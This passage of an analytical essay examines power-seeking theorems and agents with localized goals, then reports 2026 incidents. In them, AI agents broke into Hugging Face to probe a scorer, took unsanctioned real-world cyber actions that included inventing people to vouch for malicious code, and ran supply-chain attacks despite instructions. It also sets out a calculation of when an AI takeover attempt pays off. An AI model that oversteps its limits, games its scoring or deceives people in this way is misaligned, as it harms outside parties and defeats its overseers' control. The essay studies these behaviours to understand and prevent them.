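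- It has some reason to take them.
- It will take them.
- It will take enough of them to disempower humanity.

Thorstad makes similar distinctions in his 2024 paper. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The caretaker values none of these. Only the effect on its building could count against a robbery, so the caretaker would act on a reason to rob much more readily than Thorstad would.

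The regional model supports the four claims to different degrees:

| Claim | What the regional model shows |
|---|---|
| Outside resources would help | Nothing. Theorem 2 assumes this when it requires $U(b) > u$ |
| The agent has some reason to take them | This follows if a cheap lunch in the region can supply what a better plan elsewhere needs |
| It will take them | Under those conditions, an optimal agent takes at least something if it is indifferent to the region, or if it gains more than it could lose there. "Taking" includes buying |
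| It will take enough to disempower humanity | No theorem shows this. In the Bit Universe, an indifferent agent burns nearly everything in the region if it has enough uses for the energy |

The theorems also don't measure how many agents meet these conditions. Tarsney adds that a model with such specific rules about regions and resources can only weakly support a claim about a wide range of situations.

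The step to disempowerment is the largest. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that even an AI that wants power may not want it enough to seek human extinction. They compare it to a state that seeks power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people in other states. An agent indifferent to others' welfare would need some other reason to hold back, such as the losses it would suffer in a war or having no use for anything more.

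Thorstad makes five objections to using power-seeking theorems as evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe. None of them depends on his slip in restating Theorem 2.

### Premise shifting

An argument for catastrophe needs the claim that many kinds of agent would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. In Thorstad's view, Benson-Tilsen and Soares instead support the claim that their agent will sometimes make a trade-off, draining resources from the human region because it prefers what it can do with them elsewhere. He finds this neither surprising nor threatening, since most actors should sometimes move resources between regions. It would be alarming only if the trade-offs were large enough to disempower everyone.

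He accepts that an agent with no concern for humanity would treat us badly, but says we already knew this. As an example, he says he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning.

Anyone who raises the coffee bean example concedes the point that Benson-Tilsen and Soares first set out to make. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they divided the universe into regions partly to refute the argument that an agent indifferent to our region might ignore it and act only in others. Tipler had made a version of that argument in 2015, so it was worth answering. It is also the argument that matters for localized goals, and against it they prove roughly what they claim to.

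Thorstad's objection does hold against their broader statements. They write that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources "under a very general set of assumptions", and that powerful AI systems will not avoid such incentives by default. These statements cover agents that care about us as well as agents that don't. Supporting them requires knowing what goals real systems will have, which the theorems don't establish.

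### The wise fool problem

Thorstad also objects that the agents in these theorems are intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to represent or respond to the reasons against doing so. He blames this partly on modelling them with simple reinforcement learning, which is common in research on animals but leaves out much of human reasoning and planning.

This fits Turner's theorems better than it fits the regional model. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent doesn't learn. It knows the result of every plan in advance, and its utility function for the other regions can be arbitrarily complex, because their Theorems 1 and 2 require only that it be indifferent to region $i$. If we gave the caretaker a complete theory of good architecture instead of a count of warm nights, it would still take the neighbour's log whenever the log improved the building.

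Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily give the caretaker any concern for the neighbour either. The caretaker could understand exactly why the neighbour needs his firewood, and use that knowledge to steal it on a night when he wouldn't notice. Thorstad is still right to ask why such a capable system would have a goal that leaves out so much. The regional model doesn't explain this, because the goal is one of its assumptions.

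Benson-Tilsen and Soares themselves raise a different doubt about their agent's abilities. No realistic system can literally maximize expected utility, and they say their model can't show when a bounded agent, with limited knowledge and computing power, would start stripping regions. Even taking a log requires some planning. The three-night caretaker fetches the log on the first night to burn it on the third. A caretaker that looked only one night ahead would never see a benefit in fetching it, because the log provides no heat on the night it arrives.

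They do expect that a sufficiently powerful system that only approximates the ideal agent would very likely strip the same regions of resources if it could work out how. They also suggest that bounded agents might have instrumental goals that the ideal agent lacks, such as becoming more rational or learning logical truths that are hard to compute.

### Designer neutrality

Thorstad objects that power-seeking theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. In the Bit Universe, for example, designers could give the human region a large weight.

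But a large weight on the human region leads the agent to reshape that region rather than leave it alone, and to strip other regions for the resources to do so. If the human region had all the weight, the agent would have another localized goal, with people inside the target region. Besides choosing the weight, the designer has to specify what makes the region better, and Thorstad's suggestion does not do this.

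Benson-Tilsen and Soares say designers can either choose a goal that gives the agent the right incentives wherever people live, or not build powerful maximizers at all. They therefore agree with Thorstad that the outcome depends on what designers do. They disagree about how hard it is for designers to do this well, and the theorems don't settle that question.

Designer neutrality is a successful objection to forecasts of catastrophe, because we can't infer how likely a disaster is from a model that omits the people trying to prevent it. The objection has less force against the claim that localized goals are unsafe, because a designer might choose such a goal on purpose. A designer who believes that an agent can't threaten anyone if it values only one building has no reason to give the neighbours any weight in its goal. The regional model shows why that belief is wrong, however many designers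 hold it.

### Threat durability

The danger is less serious if it has a simple technical fix, and Thorstad thinks several are available. Philosophers and decision theorists have long had ways to block objectionable trade-offs, including risk aversion, bounded utility functions and moral rules that forbid some acts regardless of the gain.

Risk aversion, like diminishing returns, makes no difference in the regional model itself. A bounded utility function helps only if the bound removes the gain from taking resources. A strict rule against taking what belongs to others would protect the neighbour, if designers could make the agent follow it.

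Thorstad also proposes that the agent estimate the probability $\gamma$ that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic. The agent could multiply the act's utility by $\gamma$, or by $\gamma^2$ for a stronger effect. Or it could ignore every act whose $\gamma$ falls below some threshold.

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 4 from stripping region $h$ and 2 from leaving it alone, and that $\gamma$ is 0.4 for stripping and 1 for leaving it alone. Multiplying each utility by its $\gamma$ gives scores of 1.6 and 2, so the agent leaves $h$ alone. But the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so subtracting 5 from every utility doesn't change the agent's preferences. The utilities are then −1 and −3, the scores are −0.4 and −3, and the agent strips $h$. Stripping would now score even higher if people were more certain to judge it catastrophic.

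Even when utilities are positive, a large enough gain outweighs the reduction from multiplying by $\gamma$. If stripping were worth 4,000 instead of 4, its score would still be 1,600 with a $\gamma$ of 0.4.

The threshold avoids both problems, because an act below it stays forbidden whatever its utility. However, how well it works depends on what counts as a single act. People might not consider any one of 10,000 land purchases catastrophic, yet object strongly to their combined effect. If the estimate of $\gamma$ follows people's current opinions, the agent also has a reason to change those opinions.

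These problems don't show that every fix would fail, and Thorstad acknowledges that there is much more to say about his proposals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't claim that the danger is unfixable either. They leave open what they see as the key question, whether anyone can design a highly capable machine that pursues a simple goal, such as curing cancer, without incentives to amass resources or resist modification. Thorstad's objection succeeds against anyone who treats the theorems as proof that no one can.

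### Amorality

The last of the five objections is that these agents lack moral understanding or moral motivation. Thorstad says one would need an argument that a superintelligent system would either fail to see what is wrong with disempowering humanity or see it and not care.

The regional model assumes that an agent with a localized goal gives no weight to a region, and derives what follows from that assumption. The objection that a more moral agent would behave differently therefore succeeds against a forecast about real systems, as with designer neutrality, but not against this conditional result.

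In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad describes an informal test of such a system. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone alive with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and said its goal would be to eradicate suffering and save lives.

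This is good evidence that GPT-4o understands what people mean when they ask for a cure for cancer. But it is weak evidence of how agents with localized goals would behave, because GPT-4o weighed the aim Thorstad described against others instead of adopting it as its sole aim. GPT-4o was also answering a hypothetical question, and AI agents may behave differently when carrying out a real task.

The 2026 paper concludes that none of the leading arguments establishes a version of instrumental convergence strong enough to support fears of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. One agent, rewarded for minimizing visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he thinks these are mostly failures of very simple systems, and that such failures become less likely and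 less varied as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

Among theorems, the 2026 paper concentrates on Turner's and mentions Benson-Tilsen and Soares's as an exception to the general pattern. Thorstad's Dreamland argument against Turner, from the 2024 paper, doesn't apply to the regional model. Turner and colleagues showed that most reward functions favour keeping options open, and shutdown leaves an agent with only one possible state. Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. By Turner's method of counting, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland.

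If a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, we can't predict much about what it will do from the number of states. If the agent would actually go to Dreamland, we could prevent the danger by telling it about Dreamland. The regional model avoids this dilemma because it doesn't count reward functions or states. For the same reason, it can't show that agents with dangerous goals are common.

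### Random desires

If we know nothing about an agent's desires, we can treat them as random and ask what it would probably do. The philosopher Gallow takes this approach in *Instrumental Divergence* with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. Gallow assigns each possible world a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. The numbers are independent, and we have no reason to expect any one to be higher than the rest.

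For any two plans, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one. Gallow finds only three biases in her choices. She tends to leave less to chance, preserve her current desires, and choose options that give her more choices later.

The bias against chance comes from averaging. Suppose the value of each world comes from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If an act could lead to several worlds, with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then our uncertainty about its expected utility has a standard deviation of

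$$\sigma\sqrt{p_1^2 + \dots + p_n^2}.$$

The expected utility of an act with a certain result has standard deviation $\sigma$, while that of an act with four equally likely results has standard deviation $\sigma/2$. Suppose Sia chooses between two acts with certain results and one with four equally likely results, and no two acts can lead to the same world. The uncertain act is best about 28 per cent of the time, and each of the others about 36 per cent. The uncertain act is less often best because an average of four random numbers is less often extreme than a single one.

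Gallow stresses that these biases aren't the same as wanting resources or survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. The bias towards having more choices later would favour playing.

He also points out that a biased choice can still be unlikely. Asked for a number up to a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. Agents also don't pursue everything that would help them. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he won't try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

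A reader of Gallow's draft proposed an example in which an agent with random goals can start by improving its technology, which lets it change the world more later. The reader expected most such agents to do so. Gallow replied that he didn't know what would happen in this example. Plans that lead to more choices are more numerous, which favours them, but they are also less predictable, which counts against them. He was confident only about the comparison between any two complete plans.

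The reader replied that comparing two complete plans is the wrong test. Almost all of the best plans might begin with better technology, even if any particular plan that does so is as likely to lose to a given alternative as to beat it.

The reader's distinction is correct. This is easiest to see when the agent's desires concern only one region. Suppose the caretaker's building can be in any of ten states, and we choose at random how much the caretaker likes each one. The caretaker can bring about two of the states with its own supplies, and all ten with the neighbour's logs. Eight times out of ten, its favourite state requires the logs. In the other two cases it has no use for them, but it loses nothing by taking them if doing so takes no effort or resources.

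Gallow's symmetry still holds, because any single state that requires the logs is as likely to rank above a given state that doesn't as below it. But the caretaker usually wants the logs because they make many more states reachable.

Sia might not take the neighbour's logs. Gallow lets her care about anything that differs between possible worlds, including her own actions, so she might dislike carrying wood or want the neighbour to keep his. A goal that concerns only the building rules out such preferences. Until we account for the drawbacks of taking the logs, an agent with this localized goal is therefore more predictable than Sia and more likely to take them, as Omohundro expected.

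### Power over one region

Tarsney defends part of what Gallow rejects. In his 2025 paper, he measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first option. If that option extends the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it.

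Real options rarely compare so neatly, because most of them give an agent some possibilities and take away others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals we know nothing about. We can illustrate the choice used in his proof with ten outcomes. The agent can either rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise any one to a probability of 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

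| The agent gets a utility of 1 from | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome except one | 1 | 11/12 |
| Only one outcome | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. So neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict both agents' choices.

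Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in a limited sense, and that this may be of little use for predicting what agents will do. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would find that tempting unless they had to give up too much to get it or their prospects were already very good. He thinks instrumental convergence may be relatively uninformative in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to such power. But he also remarks that a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, which weakens Gallow's point that a bias need not make an act likely.

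The caretaker cares only about the state of its building, so it has reason to want power only over the building. Control over Mars would be worthless to it unless that helped it control the building. Near-absolute power over the building may also require few resources. With keys, a working boiler and plenty of fuel, the caretaker can already set the lobby to almost any temperature it likes this evening, and ruling the world would barely improve on that. But near-absolute power over the building's condition in a thousand years might require control over the dam, the town and whatever else could destroy the building in that time.

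### When an attempt is worth it

Neither Gallow nor Tarsney estimates the downsides and risks that a real agent would face. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the version of the power-seeking argument that Thorstad criticizes, makes them central to his analysis. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he treats a takeover attempt as a rational choice. The AI chooses a plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover, and it believes, with reasonable accuracy, that it has a realistic chance of success.

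Carlsmith groups the prerequisites under agency, motivation and incentives, which he also discusses in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*. The AI must be able to plan strategically and act on its plans, it must care about outcomes over a long period, and seeking power must be its best available option. He expects agency and motivation, or something close to them, to arise by default. Whether the incentives arise depends on factors such as how easy a takeover would be and how well people can control the AI.

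A localized goal doesn't rule out any of these. The caretaker might be a superb planner, and it might care about its building for centuries. But the goal does affect how a takeover compares with the best cooperative alternative. Let $B$ be the value of that alternative to the agent, $T$ the value of a successful takeover and $F$ the value of a failed one. An attempt with probability $p$ of success is worthwhile only if $pT + (1-p)F > B$, which means

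$$p > \frac{B-F}{T-F}.$$

Suppose a successful takeover would reduce the yearly chance of the building's destruction to 0.00001. After a failed attempt, people would demolish the building at once, so $F$ is 0. The table gives the chance of success above which a takeover is worth attempting, for two caretakers with different goals.

| Yearly hazard with cooperation | Wants the building standing in 100 years | Wants as many years as possible |
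|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 37% | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 91% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 10% |

The two caretakers care about the same building and face the same threats. If cooperation keeps the yearly hazard at 0.0001, the one that cares only about the century would need a better than 99 per cent chance of success to attempt a takeover, while the one that wants as many years as possible would attempt it at anything above 10 per cent.

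People can discourage either caretaker by making a takeover harder or by making cooperation work better for it. An agent that was certain to succeed would pass every threshold in the table, so if an argument starts by assuming a decisive strategic advantage, cooperation is unlikely to be the agent's better option.

The caretaker also has options between full cooperation and a takeover. Suppose cooperation gives it a yearly hazard of 0.001, and it could halve this by secretly diverting some of the town's flood-defence budget to its own wall. If the town caught it, people would stop helping with repairs and the hazard would double to 0.002. The caretaker that cares only about the century would steal the money if its chance of getting away with it were above 65 per cent, but would need a 91 per cent chance of success to attempt a takeover.

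## Evidence from AI agents given narrow tasks

Like the hypothetical caretaker that diverts part of a flood-defence budget, several real AI agents in 2026 went outside their assigned tasks for something they expected to be useful. They were doing cybersecurity exercises in which an agent has to find and submit a hidden piece of text, called a flag. If an agent valued only submitting the right flag, its target region would be a single line of text.

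### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a collection of these exercises called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack one program through one specified flaw and was told that any other route would count as a failure. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and was not part of the exercise.

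OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises studying the incident. Two came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running without some of its usual safeguards.

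Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete within the rules. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be beaten through the specified flaw. An agent with one of these tasks gains nothing by following the rules. In the earlier calculation for takeover attempts, the cooperative alternative $B$ is then worth no more than failure $F$. If getting caught is no worse than failing, an agent that values only a pass should cheat whenever cheating has any chance of success.

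The agents soon worked out how to produce valid flags without attacking the programs. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained their flags. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how to pass this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's scoring system made no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

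An early account in Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that this was usually a secondary motive. They used an AI model to tag the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
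| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent seemed to be mainly after the scorer, and about 30 per cent after solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the classifying, and the investigators warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

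The agent in the regional model knows the result of every plan, so it would have submitted its flag and finished without going to Hugging Face. The real agents didn't know how OpenAI would score them. Finding out would have been valuable, because they would then have known to submit. Ignorance can therefore give an agent with a small goal a reason to look for resources elsewhere that a better-informed agent with the same goal wouldn't have. But many of the agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help them and just hoped to find something interesting there.

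The 1,200 agents were a small fraction of those OpenAI launched, but we can't conclude that the others obeyed the rules. OpenAI supplied the transcripts that the investigators read, and found most of them by searching for agents that had used the message board. Of the 533 agents on the board that were active during the attack, over 90 per cent joined in, but we can't estimate from a sample selected this way how often an agent with a narrow task starts looking outside it.

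### Ten runs out of 122

For a rate, we need a test that counts every run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, found one by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of an exercise in which agents had to break into simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, an agent also acted against real people or organizations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in the same run. That leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

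| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share without any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 97% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 92% |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

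The ten runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and it left public messages offering to collaborate. Later agents found and used its accounts and materials. According to OpenAI (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol agent also reused access that another company's agent had left in public view. Without the first agent's activity, some of the later runs might have stayed in scope.

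The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. If each run had an independent 6.6 per cent chance of going wrong, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no incidents. By the same standard, a single model with nine clean runs could have a true rate as high as 28 per cent.

AISI had made it easy for the agents to go beyond the scope of the exercise. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The instructions listed the systems the agents could attack and several they couldn't, but didn't explain what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going out of scope.

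That mistake can't explain every case, because AISI found that agents went outside the exercise even in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether the agents understood that the people they were deceiving were real.

In another case, the test itself seems to explain most of what happened. OpenAI describes an exercise in which the security company Irregular told models that they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. It left the permitted area with no apparent reason to want anything outside it.

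In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier (2026) calls cases like AISI's "genie behavior." The label fits an agent that does its task by means the user would have forbidden, but not a model that has mistaken a real website for a simulated one.

### Attacks in simulation

In September 2026, AISI published a test of whether OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, would do something similar in a simulation where it couldn't harm anyone. The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. These attacks were outside the scope of the exercise. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

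70.8 per cent of Astra's runs and 93.7 per cent of Sol's ended without a completed attack. The share that stayed in scope may be lower, because these figures would include any run in which the agent created false identities and then gave up.

Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. Suppose both models attempted an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but Sol succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in about 97 per cent. This would produce the same two figures, even though the models were equally willing. Astra is certainly the better hacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI exercise in which Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 11 runs that went to completion, while Sol never broke in. But AISI also says that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity at a higher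 rate than the older models, so skill at completing attacks probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The conditions again encouraged agents to look for another route. AISI had switched off the cyber filters and, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, had also given Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts. An agent that reads such a summary has good reason to think the permitted routes won't work.

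According to Help Net Security, AISI then reworded the instructions to explicitly confine the agents to a list of local systems. Of these tests, this one comes closest to a controlled experiment on task boundaries. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear wording can't explain all of its attacks, though it may explain many. To estimate how many, we would need the attack rates before and after the change, with the task, tools and chance of success held constant.

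Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, and they attacked less often. A request for permission is therefore poor evidence that an agent will respect the boundary.

In realistic browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take excessive access or get around controls. This is compatible with AISI's result, because an agent that can finish its office work with the files it already has gains little by going elsewhere, whereas AISI's agents faced a hard problem and had reason to expect the permitted routes to fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that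 the model is reliable across settings.

AISI's main doubt about its result is that Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was simulated and behaved differently because of them. It could have attacked more freely because nobody would get hurt, or behaved better because it suspected a test.

### An assigned task and a final goal

All of these agents had narrow tasks, but that doesn't show they had localized final goals, because we can't infer an agent's final goal from the instructions someone gives it.

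Suppose a plumber comes to mend the caretaker's boiler. His task is limited to that boiler, but he may value his wage, his reputation or getting home early. If he takes a length of pipe from the house next door, this shows that the pipe was useful for the job and that he was willing to steal it, but not that he values working boilers for their own sake.

OpenAI had told the Hugging Face agents to get the flag through a particular flaw. Instead of pursuing that task, they spent days looking for ways to make it appear that they had completed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. A desire for a passing score would explain their interest in the scorer much better than a desire to complete the task as described.

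Wanting a passing score doesn't explain everything the agents did either. Wijk and colleagues found agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own attempt because the results would help others. Some of these agents reasoned that their own chance was already close to zero. If an agent values only its own score and has no chance left, helping others doesn't conflict with its goal, but it has no reason to help, like the two-night caretaker with a third log in reach. Agents also shared discoveries when they could see no benefit to their own task.

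Perhaps these agents valued the success of the whole group, which would be a broader goal than one flag, or perhaps they were just following a habit. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes involved collaborating with other agents, which could explain why they treated requests from the message board as instructions. The investigators had no mandate to examine the training.

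The agents did show some concern for people outside. Many recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access because it would be social engineering, and the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. But in most cases, such concerns didn't change what the agents did. This resembles Theorem 3, where a small concern for a region doesn't protect it from an agent that stands to gain more elsewhere. However, the agents rejected the email while continuing with the break-in, which looks more like following learned rules than giving consistent weight to other people's interests.

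GPT-4o rejected a monstrous plan when Thorstad described it in conversation. The Hugging Face agents, working on an actual task, often stated the right objection and carried on anyway. A model's ability to say what is wrong with an action is therefore a poor guide to whether it will take that action.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation of these incidents implies that a different change should keep the agents in scope:

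| Explanation | What should keep the agent in scope | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | A plain statement of the boundary | Astra still completed some attacks, and many Hugging Face agents knew they were out of scope |
| A misconfigured test | A working exercise with a permitted solution | Some agents in AISI's exercise went outside even with the instructions they needed |
| Training that rewarded completing tasks by any route | Training that stops rewarding such routes | Agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May |
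| A localized final goal | A permitted route at least as good as any outside one | None of these tests isolated this |

More than one of these explanations can be true. An impossible exercise gives an agent a reason to cheat, and vague instructions let it treat cheating as allowed. Training and final goals aren't competing explanations, because training may have given the agent its goal. Training may also have produced only a habit of trying every available route. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That makes a fault in one exercise a less likely explanation, but we would expect the same result from either a habit or a goal.

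In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) says it plans to change pretraining and reinforcement learning and to tighten network security for its tests. If agents trained with these changes stay in scope on the same exercises, that will support the training explanation. According to The Decoder, METR's proposed questions for investigators include whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether it emerged suddenly. A sharp rise in misbehaviour after a run that had rewarded cheating would be strong evidence about the cause, but it wouldn't show whether the run had produced a goal or a habit.

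To separate those two, an experimenter could give some agents an exercise that they could certainly solve by permitted means, and others an exercise that they couldn't. In each group, half would have access to an outside resource that could help, and half to one they knew to be useless. An agent that valued only a pass would have a reason to go outside only when the permitted route failed and the outside resource could help. An agent with a habit of exploring would sometimes go outside in all four cases. The instructions would have to state the boundary equally clearly every time, or the experiment couldn't rule out confusion about what was allowed.

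The experimenter could also tell some agents, truthfully, that nobody would score their run. An agent that valued the score would lose interest in the scorer and probably in the problem. An agent that valued solving the problem would keep working on it, using any means that would solve it, and would have no reason to fake a solution.

Even these experiments would provide little evidence about more ambitious localized goals, such as keeping a building standing for a century. In the 2026 exercises, an agent's run usually ended when it submitted its result. To find out whether an agent would protect its result after finishing, an experimenter would have to leave it running with working tools and nothing left to do.
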